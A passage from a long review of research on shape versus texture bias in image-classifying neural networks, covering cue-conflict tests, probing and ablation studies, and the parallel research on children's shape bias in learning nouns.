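Among the answers that matched either cue, the networks' average share of shape answers rose from 56% to 70% with shading. Even with bare outlines, every network except Swin gave more shape answers than texture answers. For the standard ResNet-50, the share was 56% without shading and 69% with it, compared with 22% on the original conflict images. The plain black backgrounds probably explain part of the increase over the original images, since Tartaglini and colleagues also found far more shape answers after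 removing the texture around the object.

Cutler and colleagues then asked whether people and networks use shading in the same way. Shading made no significant difference to people's accuracy on typical views, where the object faced them or stood in profile (95% with or without it), but it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% on less typical views, such as an elephant from behind. It helped the networks more on typical views (12 percentage points) than on less typical ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that makes a picture resemble the training photographs.

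The networks' result fits that account. The result for people is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were already 95% correct on typical views without shading and had little room to improve.

To find out whether the networks lacked information about shape or just didn't use it, the researchers retrained the ViT, which had done best. Before retraining, it named the shape in 62% of the shaded pictures, 30 points below people. The researchers froze everything except the final layer, which converts the network's features into an answer, and trained that layer to name the shape whatever the texture. Accuracy rose to 98% on shaded pictures and 83% on bare outlines, although the training included no bare outlines. The frozen features must therefore have contained information about shape that the original final layer weighted too lightly. Retraining all the layers raised accuracy above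 97% in every condition.

Retraining is a good control for the unfamiliarity of the images, because the network sees thousands of pictures in the same style. But in this experiment, the same 100 objects appear in both training and testing. The researchers held back a fifth of the pictures for validation, but these showed the same objects with other textures or from other directions. The network could have learned the contours of ten particular elephants without learning anything that would help it recognize a new one.

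In another version, a network trained only on typical views could still recognise the objects from untypical ones. For bare outlines, this is also less impressive than it sounds, because an object's outline from behind is roughly the mirror image of its outline from the front.

The retraining also didn't test whether the network used the arrangement of the parts. A trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from the other nine categories, wherever the trunk is attached. Testing the retrained network on elephants with the trunk in the wrong place would show whether it had learned the whole shape or only a better set of fragments.

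## Shape information inside the network and shape in its answers

A network can contain information about shape that has almost no effect on its answers. Cutler and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this when they retrained a ViT's final layer. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features it receives, so a feature that varies little or has small weights rarely changes which class scores highest.

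Suppose one unit outputs 0.4 when an image contains cat-like contours and 0.1 when it doesn't, while another outputs 3.0 when the image contains elephant skin and 0 when it doesn't. If the final layer gives both a weight of 1, a cat with elephant skin scores 0.4 for "cat" and 3.0 for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant". The contour unit still distinguishes cats from other shapes, so a new classifier trained to name the shape could give it a weight of 20 and ignore the other unit.

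Researchers look for such information with a linear probe. They freeze the network, show it pictures, record the list of activations *h* at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict a label from that list:

$$p(\text{class} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here *W* holds one set of weights per class, *b* holds one constant per class, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The test measures accuracy on new pictures without using the network's own answers. High accuracy means that weighted sums of the activations separate the classes.

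### Probing the cue-conflict images

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained separate probes to classify the shape and the texture of the 1,200 cue-conflict images. The table compares the probes with the networks' answers. Training with centre crops gave these two networks slightly higher shape-bias scores than the versions described earlier.

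| | Probe names shape | Probe names texture | Network answers shape | Network answers texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, end of convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The ResNet-50 shape probe identified the shape about four times as often as the network did. The texture probe identified the texture nearly twice as often as the network did, so part of the gain must come from training the probes on hybrids, while the network was trained only on photographs. But this difference in training can't easily explain why the gain is so much larger for shape.

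Shape was easier to read than texture in all of AlexNet's convolutional layers, although texture became easier to read from layer to layer. Shape then became harder to read and texture easier in the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every position. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy dropped at the final pooling step, which averages each of 2,048 feature maps over all its positions. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

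This matters for interpreting the 66.2%. ResNet-50's final layer receives only the averages, so it could not have used everything the probe read before pooling. The averaging also cuts the probe's input from about 100,000 numbers to 2,048, so the probe has fewer accidental details to fit.

The test images probably made the shape task easier than the texture task. Each of the five train-test splits held back some object photographs and some texture images, and the test sets averaged 483 hybrids, or 40% of the total. That is the expected size if the researchers held back one of the ten photographs and one of the three textures in each category, then tested on every hybrid that contained either. In that case, about three quarters of the test hybrids used an object photograph that had appeared in training with other textures, while only about a sixth used a texture image that had appeared in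 training. The shape probe could therefore often succeed by recognising the contours of a particular cat from the training images.

Style transfer also preserves some of this information by design, because it matches each hybrid's activations in a deep layer of VGG-19 to those of the object photograph. The deep layers of other ImageNet-trained CNNs are therefore likely to retain some information about the object.

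In a cruder test, the same kind of features reflected texture far more than shape. For each hybrid, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found the five others with the most similar activations, excluding any made from the same photograph or texture image. In a second version of ResNet-50, the neighbours' vote matched the hybrid's texture category for 60.5% of images and its shape category for 4.3%. This comparison weights every unit equally, whereas a probe can pick out the few combinations of units that track shape. Shape can therefore be decoded from these networks, even though texture accounts for much more of the similarity between hybrids' activations in ResNet-50.

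### Counting shape units

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how many of a layer's units encode shape. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which people have marked every object's pixels, and made five versions of each, repainted with different textures. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape but differ in texture, while photographs of different kinds of object repainted with the same texture have only the texture in common.

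For each unit *i*, they calculated the correlation $\rho_i$ between its responses to the two members of many such pairs. If a unit responds to three photographs with 1, 3 and 5 in one texture and with 2, 4 and 6 in another, the correlation is 1 and the unit is carrying something that survives the repainting. Under certain assumptions about how the responses are distributed, the correlation also sets a minimum for the mutual information between them, which is the amount that one response reveals about the other:

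$$\text{MI}_i \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - \rho_i^2)$$

They summed the correlations over all units to get a shape score and a texture score. They then applied a softmax to these two scores and a baseline score to divide the layer's 2,048 units into shape, texture and everything else.

| Network | "Shape" units | "Texture" units |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
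| ResNet-50, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

These numbers do not count identifiable units. A softmax gives every category a positive share, so even a layer with no correlation for shape would be credited with some shape units. BagNet-9, whose units each receive input from a patch only 9 pixels wide, still gets 276. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline, and rely on comparisons between networks.

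The comparison with the stylized network is difficult to interpret because the researchers repainted the test photographs with the same algorithm that produced Stylized-ImageNet. That network had therefore trained on the kind of change its units needed to withstand. The pairs that "share a shape" also share a background layout and anything else the repainting preserves.

Within ResNet-50, the shape share rose from 12.5% in the first of five stages to 17.0% in the last. Training on Stylized-ImageNet changed the share only in the last two stages, and it reached 26.2% in the final one. In AlexNet, the share peaked at 21.7% after the last pooling layer and fell to 18.0% in the last layer before the output, which is consistent with the probe results. The two methods gave different results for texture, whose share fell through AlexNet's convolutional layers even as it became easier to decode with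 probes. However, the methods use different tasks. Each pair shares one texture image, so a unit can contribute to the texture share just by responding to that image's colour, whereas a probe has to classify different pieces of elephant skin as the same texture.

### Recovering an object's outline

Islam and colleagues also measured how much of an object's silhouette they could recover from a frozen network. They trained a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belong to an object, and another to assign each pixel a class. The score is the area where the prediction and the true region overlap, divided by the area covered by at least one of them, averaged over the classes. If both regions cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%.

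| ResNet-50 | Outline, one layer | Pixel classes, one layer | Outline, three layers | Pixel classes, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0% | 6.1% | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6% | 50.9% | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained together with the read-out | 80.2% | 62.7% | 82.2% | 68.1% |

With three layers, the frozen ImageNet network came within 2.4 points of one trained for the task, although ImageNet training never required it to locate an object's edges. The outline score was 77.1% after 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet and 79.4% at the end. Islam and colleagues describe this as 97% of the final score, but an untrained network scores 58.0%, so the first 10 passes produced about nine tenths of the improvement from training.

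They also report a "surprising" amount of shape information in the early stages. A one-layer read-out scored 44.7% on the first stage of the trained ResNet-50, 59.6% on the third and about 71% on the last two. But the first-stage score is lower than the 48.0% from the last layer of an untrained network, so it is weak evidence that the first stage has learned anything about objects. Combining several stages raised the score to 77.3%, which suggests that earlier stages hold some detail that the last one lacks.

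A more basic problem is that a read-out can find an outline without using shape. Marking every furry pixel in a photograph of a cat on a sofa, for example, produces a good silhouette of the cat. When Islam and colleagues tested the read-outs on repainted photographs, where object and background have similar textures, the ImageNet network's outline score fell to 45.7% and its pixel-class score to 8.5%. The stylized network did better, with 60.3% and 26.4%. The fall is what we would expect if the read-outs had been relying on texture, though some of it may reflect the unfamiliar style, since they were trained on ordinary photographs.

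*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a better control, in which linear probes were trained on photographs to classify each patch as object or background, then tested on the same scenes with each region filled with a random texture or colour. Across 25 vision transformers, the probes still did better than a guess based on position alone, and for several models they lost no accuracy. Probes on randomly initialised versions of the models did much worse. Accuracy fell substantially more for most models trained to classify ImageNet photographs than for the others, mainly when the regions were filled with plain colours.

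The probes were also more likely to label a region as "object" if it was surrounded by another region or bulged outwards, even when the shapes were meaningless, but symmetry had no clear effect. This is good evidence that many transformers encode outlines using information other than texture. It is only weak evidence about object recognition, because a patch can be labelled "object" without any information about which object it belongs to, and the information used for this labelling was strongest in the middle layers, well before the output.

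### What training strengthens and suppresses

In photographs, shape, texture and colour tend to go together, so it is hard to tell why a network encodes one of them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled all three by building 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They also used pictures of a large letter made of many copies of a small one, counting the large letter as shape and the small one as texture.

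Probes could read all these features from untrained networks, colour best, then shape, then texture. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Because random filters preserve much of the image, an untrained network is a stricter baseline than chance, and reading shape from a trained network doesn't by itself show that training put it there.

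Hermann and Lampinen then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one feature while the others varied independently. Training made the target feature easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other features became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance, so a network trained only to classify textures still carried some information about shape.

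When two features each predicted every label, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in untrained networks. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read from the network than it had been before training.

Partly correlating a feature with the target did little to preserve it. At a correlation strength of 0.5, for example, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. When shape was the target, colour generally stayed at or below its untrained level as the strength increased from 0.1, where the features are unrelated, and rose slightly above that level only at 0.9. The same held for texture. A feature can therefore be useful for many training images and still be weakened when another feature is more reliable.

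Networks don't always favour the more reliable feature, though. In a test without images, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a harder one that depends on combinations of digits. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a small network relied more on the easy feature once the easy feature's match rate reached 80%.

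Networks in the image experiments preferred shape to texture, whereas ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture on the hybrids. The synthetic textures were small patterns at random angles, unlike fur, so we can't assume the same preference would hold for photographs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up with simpler shapes and textures, suggests that other factors besides a feature's usefulness affect how strongly a network represents it.

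### From decodable to used

Hermann and Lampinen call a feature "represented" if a linear classifier, or probe, can decode it, but the network may not use a feature that meets this definition. In their test with zeros and ones, probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of use when the feature is easy to extract.

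The probe may also contribute to the score. Replacing Islam and colleagues' one-layer read-out with a three-layer one raised the outline score by 9 points for the ImageNet network and by 10 for the untrained one, with no change to either network. Linear probes are less flexible, but a 16-category probe on ResNet-50's features before the final pooling still has about 1.6 million weights to fit to some 700 training images. Testing on held-out images guards against simple memorisation, but less well when those images reuse object photographs from the training set.

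Even an accurate probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the labelled cue. A "texture" probe can succeed by detecting the pieces of shape, such as small clocks, that Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found in the hybrids' textures. A "shape" probe may need only a local part, such as a cat's ear. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith have some evidence against this second possibility. BagNet-17, which is limited to patches 17 pixels wide, learned to classify the hybrids' shapes less accurately than their textures. Larger regions therefore seem to help, but a 17-pixel limit excludes many local parts as well as the whole outline.

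To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of vision-language models, distinguishes ablation, which removes a component to test whether a behaviour depends on it, from activation patching, which copies in activations from another run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour.

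Islam and colleagues ablated the units most strongly associated with shape, texture or neither by setting them to zero. In the stylized network, removing 300 "shape" units lowered the pixel-class score from 53.7% to 25.8%. Removing 300 "texture" units lowered it to 27.9%, and removing 300 units associated with neither lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that this network relies more on its shape units, but differences of 2 to 4 points after a fall of more than 20 suggest that a unit's label matters little. The experiment measured the effect on the read-out, not on the network's own classifications.

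*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports an ablation that measured the effect on classification. It used Network Dissection, which labels a channel (one feature map) by the concept whose marked image regions best overlap the channel's strongest responses. Zeroing the channels labelled "texture" affected shape-based classification as well as texture-based classification, perhaps because a channel that responds to stripes can also help to outline a zebra's leg.

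*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports that a network trained with a penalty on texture gave the texture answer on about 30% of conflict images, compared with at least 55% for a standard ResNet-50. Shape accuracy rose only from 19% to 30%, so many of the lost texture answers evidently did not become shape answers. Because the penalty changed the features during training, the result can't show how the standard network would have answered with its texture information suppressed.

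Interventions on other cues show why the choice of layer matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each picture with a copy that lacked one cue, such as a water background behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. If $z$ is the original score for the predicted class, $z_{\text{removed}}$ the score for the copy and $z_l$ the score after the replacement at layer *l*, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

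$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{removed}}}$$

Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. Replacing activations in an early layer might lower the score to 6.4, undoing 90% of the cue's effect, while replacing them in a late layer might lower it only to 9.6, undoing 10%. Wang and Lu found that the effect of replacement declined in this way across datasets and architectures. By the later layers, the cue's influence had spread to other locations, so replacing the activations where it first appeared no longer removed it. They also cite work on vision transformers that count objects, in which information could be readable in late layers without affecting the answer, or could affect the answer before a linear probe could read it.

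Features also differ in how well they can be used to steer the model's output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) rewrote CLIP's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. By their measures, only 10 to 15% of the neurons and features could be used for steering. Suppressing selected features reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds and by words written in the picture.

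Neither study tested shape against texture, but Wang and Lu's procedure could be adapted to do so. An experimenter could show the network a cat outline filled with elephant skin and, layer by layer, replace the activations inside the outline with those from the same outline filled with plain grey. If the answer changed from "elephant" to "cat", the network's shape information would be enough to determine the answer once the texture was removed.

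## The shape bias in children's word learning and its use as a test for networks

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn nouns. A child who hears "spoon" in front of one spoon has to work out what else the word covers. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a famous example of this problem, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbits, white things or that particular rabbit. Psychologists proposed that children rule out most such meanings through a few built-in or learned preferences. One of these is the shape bias, a preference for extending a new noun to things of the same shape.

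### The dax experiment

Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) introduced the standard test in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*. They showed people an unfamiliar wooden object and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, the researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. The researcher held up each toy and asked "is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax.

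The participants were two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults, according to a grant summary on Grantome. They tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, and this tendency increased with age. Because the objects were invented, no participant of any age had seen them before.

In a version of the experiment without names, the researchers asked which objects "matched" the first one or "went together with" it, and the children no longer favoured shape, according to Diesendruck and Bloom's *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003). If shape were simply the most noticeable thing about these objects, the children should have favoured it with or without names. The bias therefore seems to concern what names mean.

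*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* points out that the objects in this task are very simple and that the matching object has exactly the same shape as the original. A child needs to know to match by shape, but doesn't need to analyse how an object's parts fit together. The dax test therefore reveals little about the sensitivity to global arrangement that scrambled silhouettes and visual anagrams measure.

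### Learned attention

One explanation is that children learn the bias from their first nouns. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) describe how this could happen. A child learns "ball" for several balls and "cup" for several cups, and notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After learning enough such words, the child comes to expect any object name to refer to things of the same shape, which makes new names easier to learn.

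To test this, they trained eight children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend names by shape consistently. At seven weekly play sessions, each child learned four invented names. Each name applied to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and materials, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times per session. Eight other children had no training.

A second experiment compared three kinds of training, again with eight children in each group. One group had nearly the same training as before. Another played with the same objects but never heard names for them. The third heard names for groups of objects that shared a colour or a texture. All the children then chose among three objects, one matching an example in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match 33% of the time.

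| Training | Trained groups: chose the property that defined the group | New name, new objects: chose shape |
|---|---|---|
| Named shape groups, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
| None | 36% (shape) | 34% |
| Named shape groups, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| Shape groups without names | 62% | 32% |
| Named colour and texture groups | 67% | 34% |

Only the children who had heard names for shape-based groups extended the preference for shape to new names. The training also seemed to help them learn object names outside the laboratory. In the first experiment, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names over eight weeks, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children. The two groups learned other kinds of words at similar rates.

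The vocabulary figures came from checklists that parents filled in, and the parents of trained children might have practised naming at home. The second experiment handles this problem better, because parents in the colour and texture group watched much the same naming sessions, but their children's vocabularies grew more slowly. The groups were small, though, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their categories were much more purely shape-based than those of real nouns.

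In *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (2004), Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith looked for the same connection in ordinary development. They followed eight children from an average age of 17 months, when each used fewer than 25 nouns, and tested them every three weeks. Attention to shape rose as the children began to learn nouns faster. This correlation can't show which change caused the other, so the training study is stronger evidence.

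Graham and Poulin-Dubois, in *Infants' reliance on shape to generalize novel labels*, found a strong reliance on shape at a younger age than earlier studies had. Their infants extended names for new vehicles and new animals only to objects of the same shape. This is a problem for an account in which children must learn a stock of nouns before they develop a shape bias, but the only competing cue was colour, and infants may learn to disregard colour sooner than material.

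### Shape as a sign of kind

Bloom and Diesendruck defend a rival account, in which children take a noun to refer to a kind of thing and use shape as evidence of an object's kind. They argue that the old no-name question, which asked what "goes with" an object, was the wrong comparison, because one thing can go with another without being of the same kind. They gave three-year-olds four sets of objects and asked one group to extend a name, another to find the object "of the same kind", and a third to find the one that "goes with" the original.

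The children picked the shape match in an average of 3.1 of the four sets when they extended a name, 3.2 when they looked for the same kind, and 1.9 when they looked for what went with the original. Guessing would give 1.33. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern, averaging 2.9, 3.1 and 1.4. So a name isn't necessary for the bias, at least at these ages. Diesendruck and Bloom conclude that the bias is not a product of associative learning, but their result doesn't establish this. Two-year-olds have already heard many nouns, and a question about kinds could trigger a habit they acquired from names.

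The training study doesn't settle the matter either, because both accounts could explain why children who played with unnamed shape groups failed to generalise. The result seems to support learned attention, but the children may instead have needed the names to understand that each group was a kind.

Function should in principle separate the two accounts, because an object's purpose is often a better guide to its kind than its outline. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) reports an experiment by Landau's team in which children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of paper than for a plastic fork that could do a comb's job. Diesendruck and Bloom reply that function overrides shape when it is specific enough to reveal what the maker intended. Almost anything absorbent can wipe up water, but a tool that paints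 four parallel lines was probably designed to do so. In one experiment with such a specific function, children did not favour shape.

Training can also shift children's preference for shape. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that infants can learn to extend nouns by function, and suggests that children usually use shape first because they can see it at once, while they have to handle an object to find out what it does. Both accounts are compatible with this finding. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* describes research in which showing children several examples of a category, instead of one, helped them extend its name by less noticeable similarities such as texture.

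### Is the bias an artefact of the choices on offer?

*The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005) is the most direct challenge to the shape bias. Cimpian and Markman were responding to experiments in which children learned a made-up name for a familiar object, such as a birthday cake, and had to apply it to either a top hat (similar shape) or a pie (similar kind). A child who thinks neither fits still has to choose, and may fall back on shape.

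Cimpian and Markman gave 24 children aged three to five this kind of choice with colour photographs. When the objects had very simple shapes and appeared alone, the children chose the shape match 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the shapes were slightly more complex or the objects appeared in a natural scene, they chose it 46% to 54% of the time. In a second experiment, children could also choose a blank sheet to show that none of the pictures fitted. They then chose the shape match at a rate near the 33% expected from guessing, even for simple shapes.

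The blank sheet is a good control and shows that a forced choice can exaggerate the bias. But these children already knew what a birthday cake was, whereas a dax belongs to no kind that a child knows, so shape may be the best evidence available. Children also name things by shape outside forced-choice tasks. Samuelson and Smith (2005), in *They call it like they see it*, recorded what 21 two-year-olds spontaneously called unfamiliar objects and found that shape prompted the names.

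### Substances and other languages

Children don't apply the shape bias to everything. *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, a doctoral thesis, describes experiments in which two-year-olds extended a new name for a solid object to others of the same shape, even when the material and colour differed. When the new name was for a non-solid substance, such as mud or sand, the children treated it as the name of the substance. Earlier evidence examined by Samuelson, Horst and colleagues suggests that three-year-olds also go by shape for things made of deformable materials, so rigidity alone does not determine when children use shape.

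The kind account can easily explain why children extend names for non-solid substances by material, because a puddle's outline is no guide to what the puddle is made of. Learned attention could also explain it, since early nouns for solids and for substances follow different patterns, which a child could learn separately. An early neural network by Colunga and Smith (2005) learned both from simple associations, acquiring a shape bias for solids and a material bias for non-solids.

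Most experiments have tested English speakers, so there is less evidence from other languages. Diesendruck and Bloom found a clear bias in Hebrew-speaking children. Subrahmanyam and Chen (2006) found that English- and Mandarin-speaking three-year-olds both extended names by shape, but that Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults went by material while their English-speaking counterparts still preferred shape. English grammar distinguishes countable things ("a ball") from uncountable stuff ("some sand"), and Mandarin lacks this marking, so grammar might contribute. Surroundings might also contribute, since Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) found a weaker bias among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who have less experience of manufactured objects, than among English speakers from an industrialised society. Language, culture and surroundings differ together in such comparisons, so it is hard to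 attribute the results to any one of them.

### Shape against colour in ImageNet networks

A year before Geirhos and colleagues published the cue-conflict experiment, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that ImageNet-trained networks have a shape bias. They adapted the dax task for Inception, a CNN. Each trial used three pictures: a probe, a shape match with a different colour, and a colour match with a different shape. The network had never learned a class for the probe, so the researchers compared features from its last layer before the output. If *h*(*x*) is the list of features for picture *x* and *d* is the distance between two lists, the probe $\hat{x}$ gets the label of the nearer match:

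$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{shape} & \text{if } d(h(x_{\text{shape}}), h(\hat{x})) < d(h(x_{\text{colour}}), h(\hat{x})) \\ \text{colour} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shape bias is the share of probes that get the shape label. It was 0.68 (34 of 50) on trios of photographs from a child-development laboratory and 0.97 (29 of 30) on trios from the web.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the laboratory pictures varied, with an average of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Shape bias also fluctuated within a single network during training. It is therefore risky to attribute one network's score to its architecture. The standard deviation is modest, though, equivalent to two or three trios out of 50. The trios contain only ten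 sets of objects, each on five backgrounds, so a change of answer on one set can move the score by 0.1.

The web pictures are a weaker test than the score of 0.97 suggests. In one trio, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the colour match a silver guitar capo and the shape match a black tuning fork. Besides their shape, the two tuning forks share a kind, their parts and probably a smooth metal surface. A network could match them for any of these reasons, and experiments with children use invented objects partly to avoid this problem. The network also had to choose one of the two matches, so Cimpian and Markman's objection to forced choices applies here too.

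### Negative images

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested small CNNs on negatives, in which every pixel value *x* between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − *x*. Edges stay in place, but light areas turn dark and colours reverse. In some settings, people recognise negatives almost as well as the original images. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), ten people lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on negatives of coloured traffic signs.

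Hosseini and colleagues found that a CNN with 99.5% accuracy on handwritten digits classified only 28.3% of their negative images correctly. They also trained networks in three ways on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The results are shown below.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary pictures and negatives | 78.3% | 78.5% |
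| Ordinary pictures, and negatives with the next class's label | 75.4% | 4.2% |

They conclude that CNNs "do not intrinsically display shape bias", since networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures can perform so differently on negatives. That is a fair conclusion about architecture, but accuracy on negatives is a poor measure of shape bias. A negative of a car doesn't contain evidence for some other class, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the network relied on colour. The network may have failed only because it had never been trained on such pictures, as with the silhouettes and line drawings of Geirhos and colleagues.

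The third network scored 4.2% on negatives because it had learned altered labels for them, such as "bird" for a car. It gave the correct altered label for 75.7% of negatives. To do that, it had to recognise the object and also detect that the picture was a negative, so its near-zero score is compatible with good use of shape.

Their other experiments show that a CNN can easily learn to disregard the reversal. When training included negatives of nine CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on negatives of the tenth class rose from 38.7% to 75.8%. This happened only with batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each layer to a standard average and spread. Without it, accuracy was 15.6%.

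### How many examples a network needs

ImageNet has over a thousand pictures in each class, which makes it a poor stand-in for a toddler's experience. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) therefore gave small networks training closer to that used by Smith and colleagues. Every category had a single shape, while colour and texture varied at random. They then presented a completely new object with three possible matches (shape, colour or texture) and recorded which match produced the activations most similar to the object's. They set 70% shape choices as the threshold for a substantial bias.

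Their simplest network received shape, colour and texture as three separate 20-digit strings of zeros and ones. It had no preference before training, but after three examples of each of four categories, it chose shape 80% of the time. A small CNN trained on pictures of coloured polygons needed more examples, and chose shape 75% of the time after six examples of each of eight categories. Both networks learned from few examples, but they went through them hundreds of times.

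The result shows that a general learning procedure can acquire a shape bias from names that follow shape, as the learned-attention account requires. The procedure itself does not favour shape. When Feinman and Lake labelled the polygons by colour, the CNN acquired a colour bias from just three examples of two categories. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes a similar dependence on the words taught, in agents that learned while acting in a simulated world. A notable shape bias appeared only in an agent that learned 20 shape words and no colour words.

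Feinman and Lake also compared their networks with the eight children studied by Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith. In the children, gains in shape choices from one session to the next correlated with gains in noun vocabulary, at 0.75 on average. The corresponding figure for 20 CNNs was 0.53. This similarity is less informative than it looks, because the networks' nouns were defined by shape. A network could hardly learn them without becoming more sensitive to shape, whereas a child can learn many nouns in other ways.

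The pictures also kept texture separate from shape, which photographs do not. Feinman and Lake stored texture in a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, because an untrained network already favoured shape when the texture was painted onto the polygons.

### Shape bias and texture bias in the same network

These experiments and the cue-conflict test ask different things of a network.

| Study | What competes with shape | Task | Result |
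|---|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues | Size, texture | People extend a new name | Mostly shape |
| Ritter and colleagues | Colour | Find the more similar of two pictures | Mostly shape |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nothing, but brightness and colour are reversed | Classify familiar objects | Large loss of accuracy |
| Feinman and Lake | Colour, texture | Find the most similar of three objects | Shape, after training on shape-based names |
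| Geirhos and colleagues | Texture | Classify familiar objects | Mostly texture |

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies compared shape with different cues. A network can rely on texture more than shape, and on shape more than colour. Colour seems to be a weak cue for ImageNet networks, which lose little accuracy on greyscale pictures, so we would expect Ritter and colleagues' result even from a network with a strong texture bias.

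The readout method probably matters less. Tartaglini and colleagues also compared activations, and ResNet-50 still showed a texture bias when the texture filled the background. Shape choices were less common for their unfamiliar textured shapes, the closest equivalent to a dax, than for familiar objects.

Classifying known objects and extending a new name are different tasks, even if the pictures match. An ImageNet network has seen many elephants and has learned that their skin predicts the label. It has never seen a dax, so its choice depends on which features generally produce similar activations. One network could rely on texture for known classes and on shape for new names, just as a child could recognise a familiar blanket by its pattern and still extend "dax" by shape.

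Comparisons of activations also lack the control that tied the children's shape bias to naming. The children chose differently when asked "which is a dax?" than when asked "which goes with this?", but the distance between two pictures' features is the same whatever the question. Vision-language models take written instructions along with pictures, so an experimenter can ask them both questions about the same objects. A preference for shape that appeared only when the question concerned names or kinds would be much closer to what Landau, Smith and Jones found in children.

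## Where the preference for texture comes from

Feinman and Lake's small networks learned to match objects by shape because objects with the same name had the same shape. ImageNet networks learn from over a million labelled photographs, mostly of things with characteristic shapes, but still classify by texture when the two cues conflict. Researchers have attributed this to the ImageNet task, the way training images are prepared, the ease with which networks learn texture, the lack of an early period of blurry vision like an infant's, and convolution itself. Several of these causes could operate at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against another.

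### How far small patches go

Training does little to make a network learn global shape if the network can do its task without it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) measured how accurately a network can classify images when it can't compare distant parts of a picture. They built BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that no unit receives input from a patch wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the picture, regardless of where each patch came from.

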